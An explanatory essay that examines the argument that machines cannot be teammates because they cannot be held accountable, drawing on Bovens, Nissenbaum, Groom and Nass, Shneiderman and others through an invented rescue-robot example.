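# Accountability and responsibility as arguments against machine teammates

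## The argument and its terms

People now work with robots and software in disaster response, aviation, medicine and programming, and researchers who study this work often call the machine a teammate. Some scholars object to the word, arguing that teammates have to answer to each other for their actions, and that a machine cannot answer to anyone and so is not a teammate. The dispute goes back to early research on human-robot interaction. It has become more practical since companies began to sell AI agents, which are systems built on a language model that use software tools over many steps to reach a goal.

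In an invented example, three people and a robot search a building after an earthquake. The robot drives down a corridor too narrow for the others, scans a storeroom and reports it clear, and the team moves on. A man is lying in the storeroom behind a fallen shelf. Another crew finds him alive six hours later, but the delay has made his injury worse.

If one of the three people had made that report, the others could ask her why she called the room clear and whether she looked behind the shelf. If they found her answer poor, they could tell her so, refuse to take her word next time, or ask the rescue service to suspend her. An inquiry could make her testify. Some of this also applies to the robot. The team can read its log, stop relying on it and send it back to the manufacturer. But nobody can expect the robot to care about being reproached for letting the others down, and as far as anyone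 can tell, suspending it does it no harm.

### What accountability is

Mark Bovens, a Dutch professor of public administration, developed a definition of accountability for the institutions of the European Union, and AI scholars have since adopted it. In *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), he defines accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum, the person or body to whom the actor must answer. The actor has to explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may then face consequences. Answerability is the part of accountability that involves giving reasons when asked.

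Some would leave consequences out of the definition and stop at reporting, justifying and debating. Bovens includes them because the possibility of a sanction, even one that nobody ever imposes, separates being held to account from merely handing over information. He counts as consequences fines, a career ruined by bad publicity, and a forum's veto over the actor's decision. This breadth makes it harder to exclude the robot, because a team leader who overrides it is imposing a consequence. But Bovens also requires that the actor feel obliged to come forward with an account, and it is hard to see what that would mean for a machine that sends its log wherever its software directs.

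Transparency and control describe the robot's position better than accountability does. A log that anyone may read gives the team transparency, which Bovens treats as a precondition of accountability, not a substitute for it. The team also has more control over the robot than over any human colleague, since it can switch the robot off or have its software rewritten. Bovens counts accountability as one of several forms of control, and others, such as orders and incentives, direct conduct without anyone having to justify it.

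Moral responsibility means being a fitting target of blame or praise for an act or outcome. Philosophers usually require that the person had control over the act and knew what he or she was doing. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility*, they disagree about whether moral responsibility requires free will and whether only humans can have it. A person can have either moral responsibility or accountability without the other. For example, a thief whom nobody catches is morally responsible but answers to no one, while a minister may have to answer to parliament for the blunder of an official he has never met.

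Liability is a legal duty to compensate for a harm or to bear a penalty for it. People often conflate it with responsibility, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, but the law sometimes makes a company pay when nobody has shown that it did anything wrong. In everyday use, saying that the robot "was responsible for the storeroom" means only that someone gave it the task, which doesn't imply that the robot can be blamed or made to answer for what happens there.

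### What researchers mean by a team

Human factors researchers, who study how people work with machines, borrowed their idea of a team from the psychology of human groups. *What Types of Human-AI Teams Exist?* (Hughes and Habli, 2026) traces current definitions of a human-AI team to that source. One definition it quotes requires at least one human and one AI that depend on each other and perform shared tasks towards the same goals. A longer one adds complementary abilities, roles that adapt, communication, a shared understanding of the situation, and trust, but neither definition mentions accountability.

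So a critic who makes accountability a condition of membership is adding to these definitions. The critic can reasonably reply that the psychologists were describing groups of people, who could all question and reproach one another, and may have seen no need to state the condition.

The definitions are also weak because they barely separate a teammate from a tool. Hughes and Habli sorted 53 experimental papers by kind of team. In the largest group, 18 studies, one AI advised one person, who alone made the final decision. In one study, the AI suggested a label for a photograph, sometimes of a dog whose breed was hard to identify, and the person chose the final label. It would be odd to ask the AI in such a pair to account for the decision when the person who made it can do so.

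A more neutral definition of a teammate is a member of a group that pursues a shared goal through interdependent roles. This definition leaves open whether a teammate must be accountable, which is the question in dispute.

### The argument in steps

Written out, the argument is short:

1. A teammate must be accountable to the other members of the team.
2. A machine cannot be accountable to anyone.
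3. So a machine is not a teammate.

The conclusion follows from the premises, so anyone who rejects it has to reject one of them.

The case for the first premise rests on what people in a team owe one another. Cooper, Laufer and colleagues (2022), in *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society*, draw on the philosopher Gary Watson, for whom holding someone responsible takes a social setting in which people demand certain conduct of each other and react when it does not come. What they may demand depends on the relationship, whether friendship, employment or citizenship. A rescue team looks like a clear instance. Each member walks into a building on the strength of the others' reports, and on this view, part of belonging is that the others may come to you afterwards and ask. (Victoria Groom and Clifford Nass, early critics of robot teammates, list other requirements for membership.)

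Nguyen, Späthe and colleagues (2026) give the bluntest support for the second premise in *No One to Blame*, where they argue that nobody can sue an AI system, imprison it or make it feel remorse. They compare being accountable to being a company director. Expertise alone doesn't make someone a director; an institution has to appoint them, and it appoints people it expects to be able to do the job. They argue that AI systems lack the capacities needed to be accountable, and that neither better engineering nor better regulation will provide those capacities.

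Writers on the subject often conflate the conclusion with two other claims. The conclusion, step 3, is that a machine does not meet the conditions for being a teammate, whatever anyone feels about it. One of the other claims is that people will not accept a machine as a teammate, which is a psychological prediction that experiments can test. The other is that people ought not to treat a machine as a teammate, which is a judgement about the consequences of doing so.

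One of these claims can be true without the others. Step 3 could still be true even if the three rescuers gave their robot a name and a locker and defended it against outsiders. They might also shun a machine that met every philosophical condition for membership. The claim about how people ought to treat machines needs its own support, such as evidence that calling a robot a teammate leads people to trust it too much or to excuse its manufacturer from blame. An experiment in which people blame a robot doesn't settle whether the robot is a member or whether the blame is appropriate.

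### Three ways to resist

One premise of the argument is that every team member must be accountable. Many people would say that a search dog belongs to its rescue team, though nobody asks it to justify a missed scent. If the dog is a member, membership does not require accountability, and a robot may be a member too. The critic will reply that calling the dog a member is a courtesy and that its handler is the one accountable. *AI, Trust, and Teaming* (2026) defends a similar position, called "humans-as-handlers". It places AI systems between people and simple machines, and holds that their users have a duty to handle them with judgement and care. This position is attractive, but it concedes a good deal to the critic, because it still leaves all the accountability with humans.

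Others argue that machines can be accountable. *Trustworthy AI Teammates for Software Engineering* (2026) observes that a programmer can usually ask a human colleague why he or she made a change, which requirement it serves and what risks remain. It argues that AI systems need something equivalent, and proposes logs, records of where code came from, stated rationales and checkpoints at which a human looks at the work. If all of these worked, they would give a team much of what it wants from answerability. They would not give the team anyone to sanction, and the paper leaves the human developer formally responsible for reviewing and integrating the AI's changes.

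A bolder version of this reply uses the example of companies, which feel no remorse and cannot go to prison. Bovens still counts organisations among the actors that a forum can hold to account, so neither remorse nor a body can be necessary for accountability. That seems right, and it weakens the argument of Nguyen and colleagues to the extent that their argument rests on those two things. But a company answers through people, who write the explanation and stand to lose money or position if it fails. A robot has such people around it rather than inside it, which leads to the remaining reply.

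This one accepts that the machine is not a teammate, or at least not an accountable one, and holds that humans can answer for its part. The rescue service can keep its robot, call it equipment and make a person answer for the robot's reports. That may be enough for most practical purposes, but it depends on there being a suitable person. Where there is none, there is a responsibility gap, a harm for which someone ought to be responsible although no human or machine fittingly is.

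### Nissenbaum's four barriers

In *Accountability in a Computerized Society* (1996), the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum examined how hard it is to find the person accountable for a harm, for computers in general. She returned to the question a quarter of a century later in a paper with Cooper and other colleagues. She began from Joel Feinberg's analysis of blame, on which a person is to blame for a harm if they caused it and were at fault in doing so. Accountable people step forward to answer for the harms they are to blame for. Nissenbaum described four barriers that stop this from happening.

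The problem of many hands is the difficulty of holding anyone responsible for an outcome to which many people contributed a little. Nissenbaum found it at several levels. No single person in a software company makes all the decisions, separate groups write separate modules, programs depend on other programs, and the hardware may also be at fault. With the rescue robot, one firm may have made the camera, another may have trained the software that detects people, and somebody at the rescue service may have set the confidence threshold for reporting a room clear. Machine learning involves still more people, because developers build on models that many people at other companies have trained. Cooper and colleagues nevertheless regard tracing such harms as a solvable technical problem.

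Bovens found the same problem in government and described four ways around it. A forum can hold the organisation to account as a whole, so that the rescue service answers and nobody has to work out who did what. It can hold the person at the top responsible, who takes the blame in public and then calls subordinates to account in private. It can pick any member and hold that person responsible for everything, which Bovens thinks is hard to reconcile with modern ideas of guilt except in small bodies such as cabinets. Or it can judge each individual by their own contribution. Bovens considers this the fairest option, but the problem of many hands makes it the most difficult.

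After many hands, which obscure causation, Nissenbaum's next barrier is "bugs", which obscure fault. If developers present errors as a natural hazard of software, no one seems to have done anything wrong, and the public comes to accept the damage as the "consequence of a glorious technology for which we hold no one accountable". Machine learning has made this excuse more plausible because its statistical methods are expected to produce some errors. Cooper and colleagues imagine a system that detects skin cancer with 94 per cent accuracy. When it misdiagnoses a patient, its developers can reply that they never promised better, which obscures the fact that somebody decided 94 per cent was good enough to use on patients.

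People can also blame the computer itself. Nissenbaum compared this to blaming the bullet in a shooting, because the bullet played a causal part but intended nothing. She worried that people who have found one explanation for an error look less hard for the human role in it. This barrier bears directly on the claim that people ought not to treat machines as teammates, since once a rescue service speaks of its robot as one of the team, "the robot missed him" starts to sound like a complete answer.

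Her remaining barrier, ownership without liability, can leave no one answerable even when everyone knows who was at fault. Software companies claim strong property rights in their products but disclaim responsibility for harm in their licence terms. Cooper and colleagues add that companies use trade secrecy to keep independent auditors out, and that manufacturers of robots and vehicles shift blame to the people who operate them.

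They think these barriers come from the way companies produce software and institutions adopt it, not from a fixed property of computers, so people can weaken them. One remedy they favour is strict liability, which would make the party best placed to prevent a harm pay for it whether or not anyone proves fault. This would help the man behind the shelf but do less for the three rescuers. They want to know why the robot reported the room clear, and a company can pay compensation without explaining that.

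Nguyen and colleagues are less hopeful. They used 15 papers and 27 interviews with AI professionals to list 20 conditions under which, they argue, no amount of effort will produce accountability unless the arrangement of people, systems and institutions changes. The list reflects the views of scholars and practitioners and does not measure how often accountability fails. The third reply could still hold, because a rescue service changes the arrangement if it decides before the search who will answer for the robot's reports and gives that person the means to check them.

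## Groom and Nass's case that robots fail as teammates

In the early 2000s, researchers in human-robot interaction commonly aimed to develop robot teammates that would go into dangerous places with people and coordinate with them much as another person would. Victoria Groom and Clifford Nass, communication researchers at Stanford University, challenged this goal in *Can Robots Be Teammates?* (2007). They compared robots with psychologists' findings on successful human teams, and concluded that robots might prove untrustworthy and that people would reject them. Critics of the word "teammate" still cite the paper, including the computer scientist Ben Shneiderman, who prefers to call AI systems tools.

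Groom and Nass claim that robots lack what a teammate needs, and they predict that people will reject robots for that reason.

### From mental models to distrust

McCarthy (2024), in *Designing for Work with Intelligent Entities*, lists Groom and Nass's six requirements for teammates. Teammates must share a goal, share mental models, put the group's needs before their own, see their dependence on each other as good, know and fulfil their roles, and trust each other. A mental model is a person's working picture of a situation, including what the other people in it know and want. For example, rescuers share one when they all take "clear" to mean that someone has looked behind the furniture.

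Groom explained the reasoning more clearly a year later in *What's the Best Role for a Robot?* (2008). A human rescuer has several goals at once, such as surviving, protecting the others and getting the job done. Her colleagues have the same goals, so they can usually guess what she will do when the goals conflict. A robot has a few simple goals that a person has set. Even a robot with a goal of avoiding danger might drive into a burning space, stay there and destroy itself. Groom expected its human teammates to feel frustrated, disappointed and even betrayed.

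People could sort out such surprises by talking to the robot, but in 2008 no robot came close to holding a full conversation. Groom took her model of conversation from the cybernetician Gordon Pask. In his model, each partner works out what a message means, infers what the other takes it to mean, and checks whether the two agree, because words do not carry meaning directly from one mind to another. Groom argued that without this check, people can't be certain that a robot shares their goal, so they can't trust it when there is a risk.

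Groom and Nass also thought that robots lack a sense of self, which makes it hard to see how a robot could put the group first. A rescuer who stays in a smoky corridor to guide the others out shows her commitment, because they know she is risking her life. If a robot stays, the others learn nothing about its commitment because it has no life to risk, though that may make it seem the ideal team player. Groom thought robots would need a more sophisticated hierarchy of goals, and the ability to communicate it, before they could show people that they would give up a goal of their own for the team's.

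The prediction that people will reject robots looks weaker than this reasoning. Groom herself cites a study of families who owned a Roomba, a robot vacuum cleaner, in which half formed a social relationship with it, naming it, talking to it and even arranging "play dates" with other Roombas. The philosopher Nathan Wood, in *AI, Trust, and Teaming*, recounts a news story about a bomb-disposal soldier who ran 164 feet under machine-gun fire to retrieve a disabled robot. A decade before he and Groom made their case, Nass and colleagues (1996) had set out to show that people will treat a computer as a teammate if they share an identity with it or depend on it.

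But fondness is different from the trust that Groom and Nass meant. A soldier can grieve for a robot and still check its report before walking into a room. Groom also thought that social responses could backfire, because a machine that seems human raises expectations it can't meet. If she is right, a team might welcome a robot at first and turn against it after it fails, so early affection doesn't refute the prediction.

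Groom described two less ambitious roles that robots already filled. A task completer does a job that a person sets, as when a bomb-detecting robot runs its tests and sends the data to people at a safe distance. A tool extends what people can do, as when a search robot lets rescuers see into spaces they can't enter. She thought these roles left much of robots' potential unused. She didn't claim that a robot teammate was impossible, but she wanted researchers to weigh how hard it would be to build one before they made it the goal of their field.

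### How far accountability comes into it

Accountability is not one of the six requirements. The closest Groom's later paper comes to it is her remark that when trust in a team has been damaged, the responsible party must acknowledge the violation and try to repair the relationship. This resembles answerability, since the rescuer who reported the storeroom clear would have to admit she hadn't looked behind the shelf. Groom does not say that the team must be able to judge or sanction the responsible party.

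According to *Human-Animal Teaming as a Model for Human-AI-Robot Teaming*, Groom and Nass also suggested that a team might limit its artificial members to tasks requiring less responsibility. That would limit the damage a robot could do, whoever was to blame for it. *What Is a Human?* (2007), published in the same journal issue as Groom and Nass's paper, treated accountability as a separate question. It proposed nine psychological benchmarks for human-robot interaction, including "moral accountability", autonomy, privacy and creativity. Groom later studied blame directly in *Critic, compatriot, or chump?* (2010), in which Groom, Chen and colleagues had a robot assign blame for its own poor performance.

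So anyone who cites Groom and Nass in support of the argument from accountability also has to show that teammates can only trust someone who can be held accountable.

### The Basic Compact

Groom credits the requirement to put the group first to Klein, Woods, Bradshaw and colleagues (2004), whose *Ten Challenges for Making Automation a Team Player in Joint Human-Agent Activity* describes the obligations of teamwork in more detail. The paper argues that people who work together enter into a "Basic Compact", an often tacit agreement to facilitate coordination, work toward shared goals and prevent breakdowns. The compact may require people to relax their own short-term goals, and they have to keep renewing it. In a conversation, for instance, they do this by taking turns, showing that they have understood and clearing up misunderstandings. If one person stops doing these things, the other may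 infer that he is no longer fully engaged.

Klein, Feltovich and colleagues (2004), in *Common Ground and Coordination in Joint Activity*, illustrate the compact with two drivers leaving a party. Bob doesn't know the way home, so he wants to follow Alice, who does. If Alice agrees, she has to drive more slowly and pass up complicated shortcuts, and each has to tell the other before dropping out. If a friend only mentions to Alice that Bob will be behind her, Bob won't know whether she has agreed. When she turns down several side streets, he may decide she is lost and drive off, leaving her to circle back and look for him.

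To enter the compact, a machine would have to understand and accept the team's goals and its own role. It would also have to help maintain common ground, the shared knowledge and assumptions that members rely on when they communicate. To keep the compact, it would have to correct that shared knowledge when it was wrong, and signal when it was unable or unwilling to do its part. The rescue robot would have kept the compact by reporting that a shelf had blocked its camera, and the team would then have known to look behind the shelf.

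When ice builds up on one wing, an aircraft's automation can compensate without the crew noticing. The crew may learn of the problem only when the automation is close to its limits, and then have to take over late and unprepared. Designers usually add an alarm that goes off at a fixed threshold, but Klein, Woods and colleagues point out that these tend to sound too early or too late. A human colleague, by contrast, judges what the others need to know and when. Klein, Woods and colleagues concluded that no automation "today or on the horizon" could enter fully into the compact that people have with each other. At best, they thought, machines might one day take part as a young child or a novice does.

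They wrote this in 2004. An AI agent can now restate a goal in its own words, ask about an unclear instruction and report that it is stuck, but it is much less clear whether it accepts the goal, as the compact requires. A team may not care, as long as the reports are accurate and timely.

The compact contains many obligations, mostly about what people do to prevent a breakdown or recover from one. Klein, Woods and colleagues don't list judgement or sanctions among its requirements. They do want people to be able to change the rules that bind an agent while it is running, so a poor performer can be corrected at once. In Bovens's terms, that is control, and it doesn't require the agent to justify anything.

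A critic could reply that an obligation means little if nobody may complain when someone breaks it. If Alice speeds off without a word, Bob can fairly ask her why. This seems right for Alice and Bob, who know each other, but Klein and colleagues also count driving in traffic as joint activity, where the participants are strangers who will probably never meet. They coordinate by following the rules of the road and signalling what they are about to do. A driver who cuts in may have to answer to the police but will hardly ever have to explain himself to the person he cut off. So people can work together under a compact without being answerable to each other, although in this case an outsider can still hold them to account.

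### Trust and reliance

The philosopher Annette Baier's distinction between trust and reliance, in *Trust and Antitrust* (1986), helps with the missing step. She argues that to trust someone is to depend on their goodwill, and so to be vulnerable if it is lacking. We can rely on people without trusting them, for instance by counting on their habits or their fear of punishment. Her example is Immanuel Kant, whose neighbours are said to have set their clocks by his daily walk. If he had slept in one day, they might have been disappointed, but he would not have betrayed them, because betrayal requires trust and they had only relied on his habit.

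The rescuers rely on their robot's camera as they rely on a rope. They have reason to be disappointed if the camera misses a man behind a shelf, but a colleague who says she checked the room when she was outside smoking has betrayed them. Groom may well be right that people would feel betrayed by a robot that destroyed itself. But on Baier's account, that feeling would be mistaken unless the robot had goodwill that it could fail to show.

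Wood uses a similar division from the psychologists Bertram Malle and Daniel Ullman, who found that some of the words people use to talk about trust concern performance (being reliable and capable) and others concern morality (being sincere and ethical). Wood imagines a targeting system that hits enemy vehicles dependably but takes no account of civilians nearby. People might have more moral trust in a system that strikes less reliably because its safeguards hold it back. But this could still be reliance in Baier's sense, since the soldiers would be counting on a safeguard that someone else had built. Sincerity is harder to explain as reliance. Wood accepts that designers could program a machine to give signs of sincerity, and that people might dismiss those signs as mere programming.

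Trust between teammates may not require a partner who can be held to account. Betrayal seems to require someone who could understand what they owed and act otherwise, which is close to what philosophers require for moral responsibility, but it doesn't require that anyone be able to question or punish that person. A friend who gives away a secret and dies before anyone finds out has still betrayed the person who confided in her.

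Sanctions may even take the place of trust. If a rescuer searches rooms properly only because she would otherwise lose her job, her colleagues are relying on her fear of dismissal. Answerability matters more to trust than sanctions do, especially after something has gone wrong. People who feel let down usually want a sincere explanation of what happened, much as Groom requires. Until its first serious failure, they might trust a partner that could never give one, but afterwards they would have little basis for rebuilding that trust.

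Baier warned against modelling all trust on agreements between equals, because an infant trusts its parents without being in a position to demand anything of them. The members of a rescue team are closer to equals, so the demand for an explanation fits them better. Her distinction suggests that trust between peers requires a partner who is morally responsible and can give an honest account, but it doesn't show that every team member must trust every other in this way, which the critic's argument requires. As Klein, Woods and colleagues note, organisations with high turnover use explicit procedures to make up for a lack of shared experience. A rescue team could do the same with its robot, for example by requiring a person to check any room where something blocked the camera's view.

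### Engineering the missing capacities

Many researchers accept that robots lacked the capacities Groom and Nass asked for but deny that robots must always lack them. McCarthy agrees and sees no reason to think the deficiencies are fundamental to machines. *Improving Teamwork Competencies in Human-Machine Teams* (Stowers, Brady and colleagues, 2021) suggests that engineers could add explanations that people can follow, and models of cause and effect to help a machine deal with situations it hasn't met before. It also proposes giving machines a "theory of mind", a computational model of what a teammate knows, wants and is likely to do next.

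Their example of what was missing is OpenAI Five, a team of five neural networks that beat human champions at the video game *Dota 2*. The networks coordinated well with each other but played worse when teamed with people. Researchers found that the networks were limited by what they had learned from training with other machines.

Later progress supports the engineering reply to part of Groom's case. She treated conversation as the ability that all the other requirements depended on, and language models now converse fluently about most subjects. A robot that could work out what the rescuers didn't know would also be more likely to mention the shelf. But these improvements mainly make a machine easier to understand and predict, which gives people better grounds for relying on it. They don't give it anything to lose by staying in a burning building, and an apology from it might still be only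 a well-chosen message. Stowers and colleagues doubt that machines need every human social and emotional ability to be effective teammates. If they are right, a robot could be an effective teammate even if people couldn't trust it in Baier's sense.

### Working dogs and their handlers

Other researchers think human teams are the wrong comparison. *The Application and Extension of the Human-Animal Team Model* suggests looking at how people work with animals, because animals, like robots, have limited means of expressing what they intend. People have long hunted with dogs, and dogs now search for survivors, bombs and drugs. Dogs do this without sharing a human mental model of the task or holding the kind of conversation Groom described. This is a good objection to her requirements and to the claim that every teammate must be accountable.

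The dog example doesn't show that a robot can belong to a team in the same way. A dog can be frightened and can grow attached to its handler. Wood, who defends the comparison, accepts that dogs can show sincerity and that it is unclear how an AI system could. A dog may therefore earn some moral trust that a robot can't. If people accept dogs as teammates for that reason, the example shows that a teammate need not be accountable, but a robot might still lack the qualities that lead people to accept a dog.

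Wood proposes that people act as handlers of AI systems, an idea he develops mainly for the military. Handlers would be present while the system is trained and would try to trick or break it to learn where it fails. They would not need to know exactly how it works. In the field, they would decide when it is safe to "take off the leash" and would halt a strike that put too many civilians at risk. Afterwards, they would help technicians find out what went wrong and have a say in any retraining. The handler would be responsible for the system's mistakes, just as a dog handler is responsible for the dog's.

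Wood wants handlers to see the system as a teammate, although he doesn't think it is an agent. He thinks it is risky to treat an opaque and sometimes unpredictable system like a hammer, and that people who see it as a partner will take more care. On this view, whether a machine is a teammate depends on how its handler regards it, and the machine is not a peer, because the human remains in charge. Someone who holds that machines can't be accountable could accept nearly all of this and object only to the word "teammate".

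A more serious difficulty is whether the handler can fairly answer for everything the system does. Wood points out that many machines may run the same AI system, so one fault can spread to all of them. The fault may come from bad training data or enemy interference, whereas a dog is more likely to make a mistake out of fear or frenzy. A handler who knows a dog well can often tell when it is nervous, but knowing an AI system well may not help anyone notice that somebody has tampered with its data. Making the handler responsible ensures that somebody answers, but blaming the handler is fair only if he or she could have known about the problem and acted on it.

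Wood relies on the handler's part in training to meet this condition. That could work for an army that trains its own systems, but it is harder to see how it would work for a rescue service that buys a finished robot whose manufacturer may later update the software. Wood himself says that nobody can simply buy a trained dog and fully expect it to listen. By that standard, many people who now work with AI systems are not yet their handlers.

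## The proposal to call AI systems tools because people must answer for them

Wood wants a human handler to answer for an AI system and still regard it as a teammate. Ben Shneiderman, of the University of Maryland, agrees that people must answer for such systems, but for that reason he doesn't want designers to think of the systems as teammates.

*From Augmentation to Symbiosis* (2026), a review of research on human-AI collaboration, traces the disagreement to two pioneers of computing. In 1960, J. C. R. Licklider described a "man-computer symbiosis" in which the computer would be a colleague that supplements a person's competence. Two years later, Douglas Engelbart proposed using computers to augment the human intellect, with people in control.

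### Devices for which people can take responsibility

In *Hitting the Books*, an excerpt from his book *Human-Centered AI*, Shneiderman writes that computers are "never liable or accountable", legally or morally. He says this is true in all legal systems and expects it to remain so.

Some of his other objections to "teammate" have nothing to do with accountability. He thinks the word encourages designers to copy human abilities when they could exploit what computers do better. For example, one team had a rescue robot describe its video to the operators in text messages, although they would have learned more, and sooner, by watching the video.

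In a 2021 essay for *Issues in Science and Technology*, Shneiderman argues that people who depend on automation must be able to anticipate what it will do, because they are responsible for the result. This is close to the usual philosophical view that moral responsibility requires control and knowledge. He therefore wants designers to show people the available actions and let them choose, as when someone drags a file into a trash can on a screen. He also wants every robot to carry the equivalent of a flight data recorder, so investigators can study failures and near misses.

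People can have control without doing everything by hand. Engineers long used a scale on which more automation meant less human control. As McCarthy explains, Shneiderman treats the two as separate dimensions and usually wants a lot of both. A digital camera contains a good deal of AI, but the photographer still decides what picture to take. The National Academies' *Ensuring Human Control over AI Infused Systems* gives the example of cars whose drivers choose how much help they want with parking or avoiding collisions. Shneiderman calls powerful devices like these "supertools", and uses "tele-bots" for devices that people control, often from a distance.

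His advice is for designers. He says users "should feel fine" about describing their computers as teammates, so he would not object to rescuers who give their robot a name and a locker.

### Surgical robots, drones and Mars rovers

A surgeon using the da Vinci surgical robot sits at a console and guides instruments inside the patient's body. The manufacturer says that "Robots don't perform surgery." Unless the equipment malfunctions, the surgeon determines every cut, so it is clear who must answer for it. But this makes the da Vinci a poor example for deciding who must answer when a robot reports on its own that a room is clear.

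Drones can hover, return home or follow a series of waypoints on their own, but an operator chooses the waypoints. Shneiderman notes that the US Air Force stopped calling its drones "unmanned" and began calling them "remotely piloted" to clarify who was responsible. Many of the pilots work from a base in Nevada and suffer psychological trauma much like that of pilots who fly over war zones. The new name helps because it is accurate. If software chose the targets, the name "remotely piloted" would hide that fact, which an inquiry would need to know.

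The Mars rovers come closest to acting on their own. Radio signals take minutes to reach Mars, so nobody on Earth can steer a rover around a rock in real time. The rover detects obstacles with its own sensors and makes some movements independently. But Shneiderman points out that dozens of people in NASA's control centres operate the rovers' various systems. Hardly anyone who uses an AI agent has that kind of support.

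A programmer may ask an AI agent to fix a bug and leave it to work. The agent might look up the bug's history, edit several files, update the tests and propose a finished change. *Trustworthy AI Teammates for Software Engineering* argues that this begins to resemble collaboration more than the use of a tool. The programmer chose the goal but may not be able to anticipate the steps.

The user still decides whether to accept the agent's change, as Shneiderman could reply, but her control depends on how well she can review work she didn't do. Other agents send messages or delete files before anyone has reviewed anything. According to McCarthy, critics of the tool view consider its usual examples, such as cameras, GPS devices and surgical robots, too simple for the work people have in mind when they talk about teammates. This criticism seems fair. The rovers show that people can stay in charge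 of a highly automated machine, but only with a lot of staff and time to plan.

### Real and false peers

Evans, Robbins and the computer scientist Joanna Bryson (2023) make a more philosophical case against the language of teamwork in *Do We Collaborate With What We Design?* They argue that collaboration assumes parties of similar status. Both must be capable of comparable intentional action, moral agency or moral responsibility, or at least behave as if they were. They hold that current AI systems don't meet this condition and want a sharp distinction between "real and faux peers". Shneiderman credits Bryson in his slides with the principle that "Humans, not robots, are responsible agents", though he credits it to Margaret Boden in his book.

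They call the machine's position heteronomy, which means that someone else sets its ends. The machine may choose the means with a lot of independence, but at least one human always chooses the ends. This description fits the programmer's agent better than Shneiderman's examples do, because it explains how the agent could choose its own steps without being a peer.

The person who decides what a machine is for may not be the person who works with it. Evans, Robbins and Bryson call AI in the workplace primarily an extension of capital, not of labour, because employers will probably own most people's AI "co-workers". For example, an AI assistant in a call centre might suggest replies to a clerk and also report to her manager how long she spends on each call. If she thinks of it as a colleague, she may forget that it serves her employer's interests. This is a good reason to be careful with the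 word "colleague" even if nothing ever goes wrong.

The requirement of similar status is harder to defend. It allows for differences in rank, since a surgeon and a trainee are both moral agents. But most people would say that a parent and a four-year-old can bake a cake together, even though the child bears little moral responsibility for anything. Evans, Robbins and Bryson could reply that the child acts intentionally and that this is enough. Moral responsibility would then be unnecessary for collaboration, and the question would be whether an AI agent that plans towards a goal also acts intentionally.

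Their point about ends has a similar problem, because employees also pursue ends their employer has chosen. An employee can refuse or resign, and has purposes of her own outside work. That is probably the difference that matters, but it concerns independence more than accountability.

### Credit and blame

Advait Sarkar, who studies how people interact with computers, objects to the language of collaboration because it hides human work. Sarkar points out in *Enough With “Human-AI Collaboration”* (2023) that ordinary software involves a maker and a user, who each get credit for what they do, whereas almost every AI system also relies on people who label its training data. Kenyan workers earned less than two dollars an hour for work on ChatGPT's toxicity filters, and the work left many with lasting mental health problems. Sarkar argues that calling the AI a collaborator gives it credit for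 the judgement of workers like these.

Sarkar compares them to Antoine, an enslaved gardener in Louisiana who worked out how to graft pecan trees. A later owner of the plantation entered the nuts in an 1876 exhibition, where they won an award. Sarkar says nobody would speak of "carpenter-hammer collaboration", and that human-AI collaboration is really collaboration between humans, "distanced and disguised".

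Sarkar's complaint is about credit and labour, not blame for failures. Part of it also applies to blame, since a word that hides the people behind a system can hide the ones at fault. But it isn't obvious that calling AI a tool would make the data labellers any more visible, because on Sarkar's own account the usual model of a tool includes only its maker and its user. He accepts that changing the terminology won't solve the problems he describes, and that people who speak of collaboration mean well and want to offer an alternative to a future in which machines replace workers.

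Whether a machine is a peer is a separate question from whether calling it one lets people escape blame. Someone could be sure that AI systems are tools and still think the word "teammate" is harmless. The claim about blame depends on how people react to the word. McCarthy (2023), in *Tools or Teammates?*, asked an online group of human factors researchers about the two labels. One of them, Christopher Miller, wrote that he blames himself when he hits his thumb with a hammer, but would be more likely to blame a robot that did something to harm the team. Shneiderman likewise cites Lionel Robert of the University of Michigan, who warns that humanlike robots can create false expectations of robot responsibility.

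Some evidence suggests that the word "teammate" makes responsibility less clear. In *To LLM, or Not to LLM* (2026), a study of designers and developers who use language models, one participant said that once the AI feels like a collaborator, "it's not obvious who owns the outcome anymore." But participants who couldn't establish who was accountable delayed using these systems, restricted them or avoided them, which suggests they weren't looking for something to blame. Participants also found it helpful to treat the AI as a teammate in brainstorming, where a person would interpret the output anyway.

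Other evidence suggests that people do not use an AI partner to excuse themselves. *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-Human teams* (2026) reports four studies with 1,801 participants, who held a person more responsible for a mistake when that person's partner was an AI than when it was another human. This is somewhat reassuring about users but not about makers, because people who focus on the human in the pair may pay less attention to the company that built the AI. The evidence is still thin, and *What’s in a Name?* (2026) notes that use of "AI teammate" has outpaced research on the term.

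Calling an AI system a tool can also help its manufacturer escape blame, because the manufacturer can always say that the customer used the tool badly. Shneiderman believes designers and marketers of commercial products recognise that they and their organisations are morally accountable and legally liable. That seems too generous, given the licence disclaimers and blame-shifting that Cooper and colleagues described.

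### Teammates of humans

In June 2022, Shneiderman debated the question with Mica Endsley, a human factors researcher, and published their discussion in his email newsletter. Endsley had chaired the committee that wrote the National Academies' *Human-AI Teaming* (2021). McCarthy quotes a line from the exchange that summarizes how people should use a supertool: "preview first, select and initiate, then manage execution". This procedure suits a camera or a surgical robot but is harder to follow when a machine takes hundreds of small steps.

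When McCarthy put his question to the online group a year later, Endsley gave her committee's reasons for speaking of teams. Humans and AI working together can meet the definition of a team. The concept also draws attention to adaptability and to members backing each other up. As technology becomes more capable, it also needs to coordinate more with people. She admitted that very little AI at the time acted like a teammate.

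The tool view seems weakest when applied to backup. A rescuer who has skipped a room might want the robot to tell her so, even though she hasn't asked. Someone can decide in advance that the robot should do this, but nobody can preview the warning or choose when it comes. Shneiderman could still call such a robot a supertool, but he would have to allow that part of its value lies in doing things its user didn't choose.

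Nancy Cooke, who served on the same committee, suggested thinking of machine teammates as "members of another species". She holds that a machine can be a teammate without being humanlike or in charge. McCarthy similarly distinguishes "teammates of humans" from "human teammates". A teammate of humans cooperates with people on interdependent tasks, whereas a machine would have to be as capable as a person to count as a human teammate. Critics say that supporters of the tool view often confuse the two. Sarkar, for instance, asks whether an AI behaves "in all important respects as a human collaborator does". HFES's *Book Review* of *Human-Centered AI* likewise describes the teammate Shneiderman opposes as a partner that behaves as much like a cooperating human as possible.

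This distinction is a good answer to Shneiderman's worry that the word "teammate" leads designers to imitate people, but it doesn't address his argument from responsibility. Someone who thinks teammates must answer to each other will expect this of a teammate of any species. Cooke's definition gives team members different "roles and responsibilities", but "responsibilities" here means only assigned tasks.

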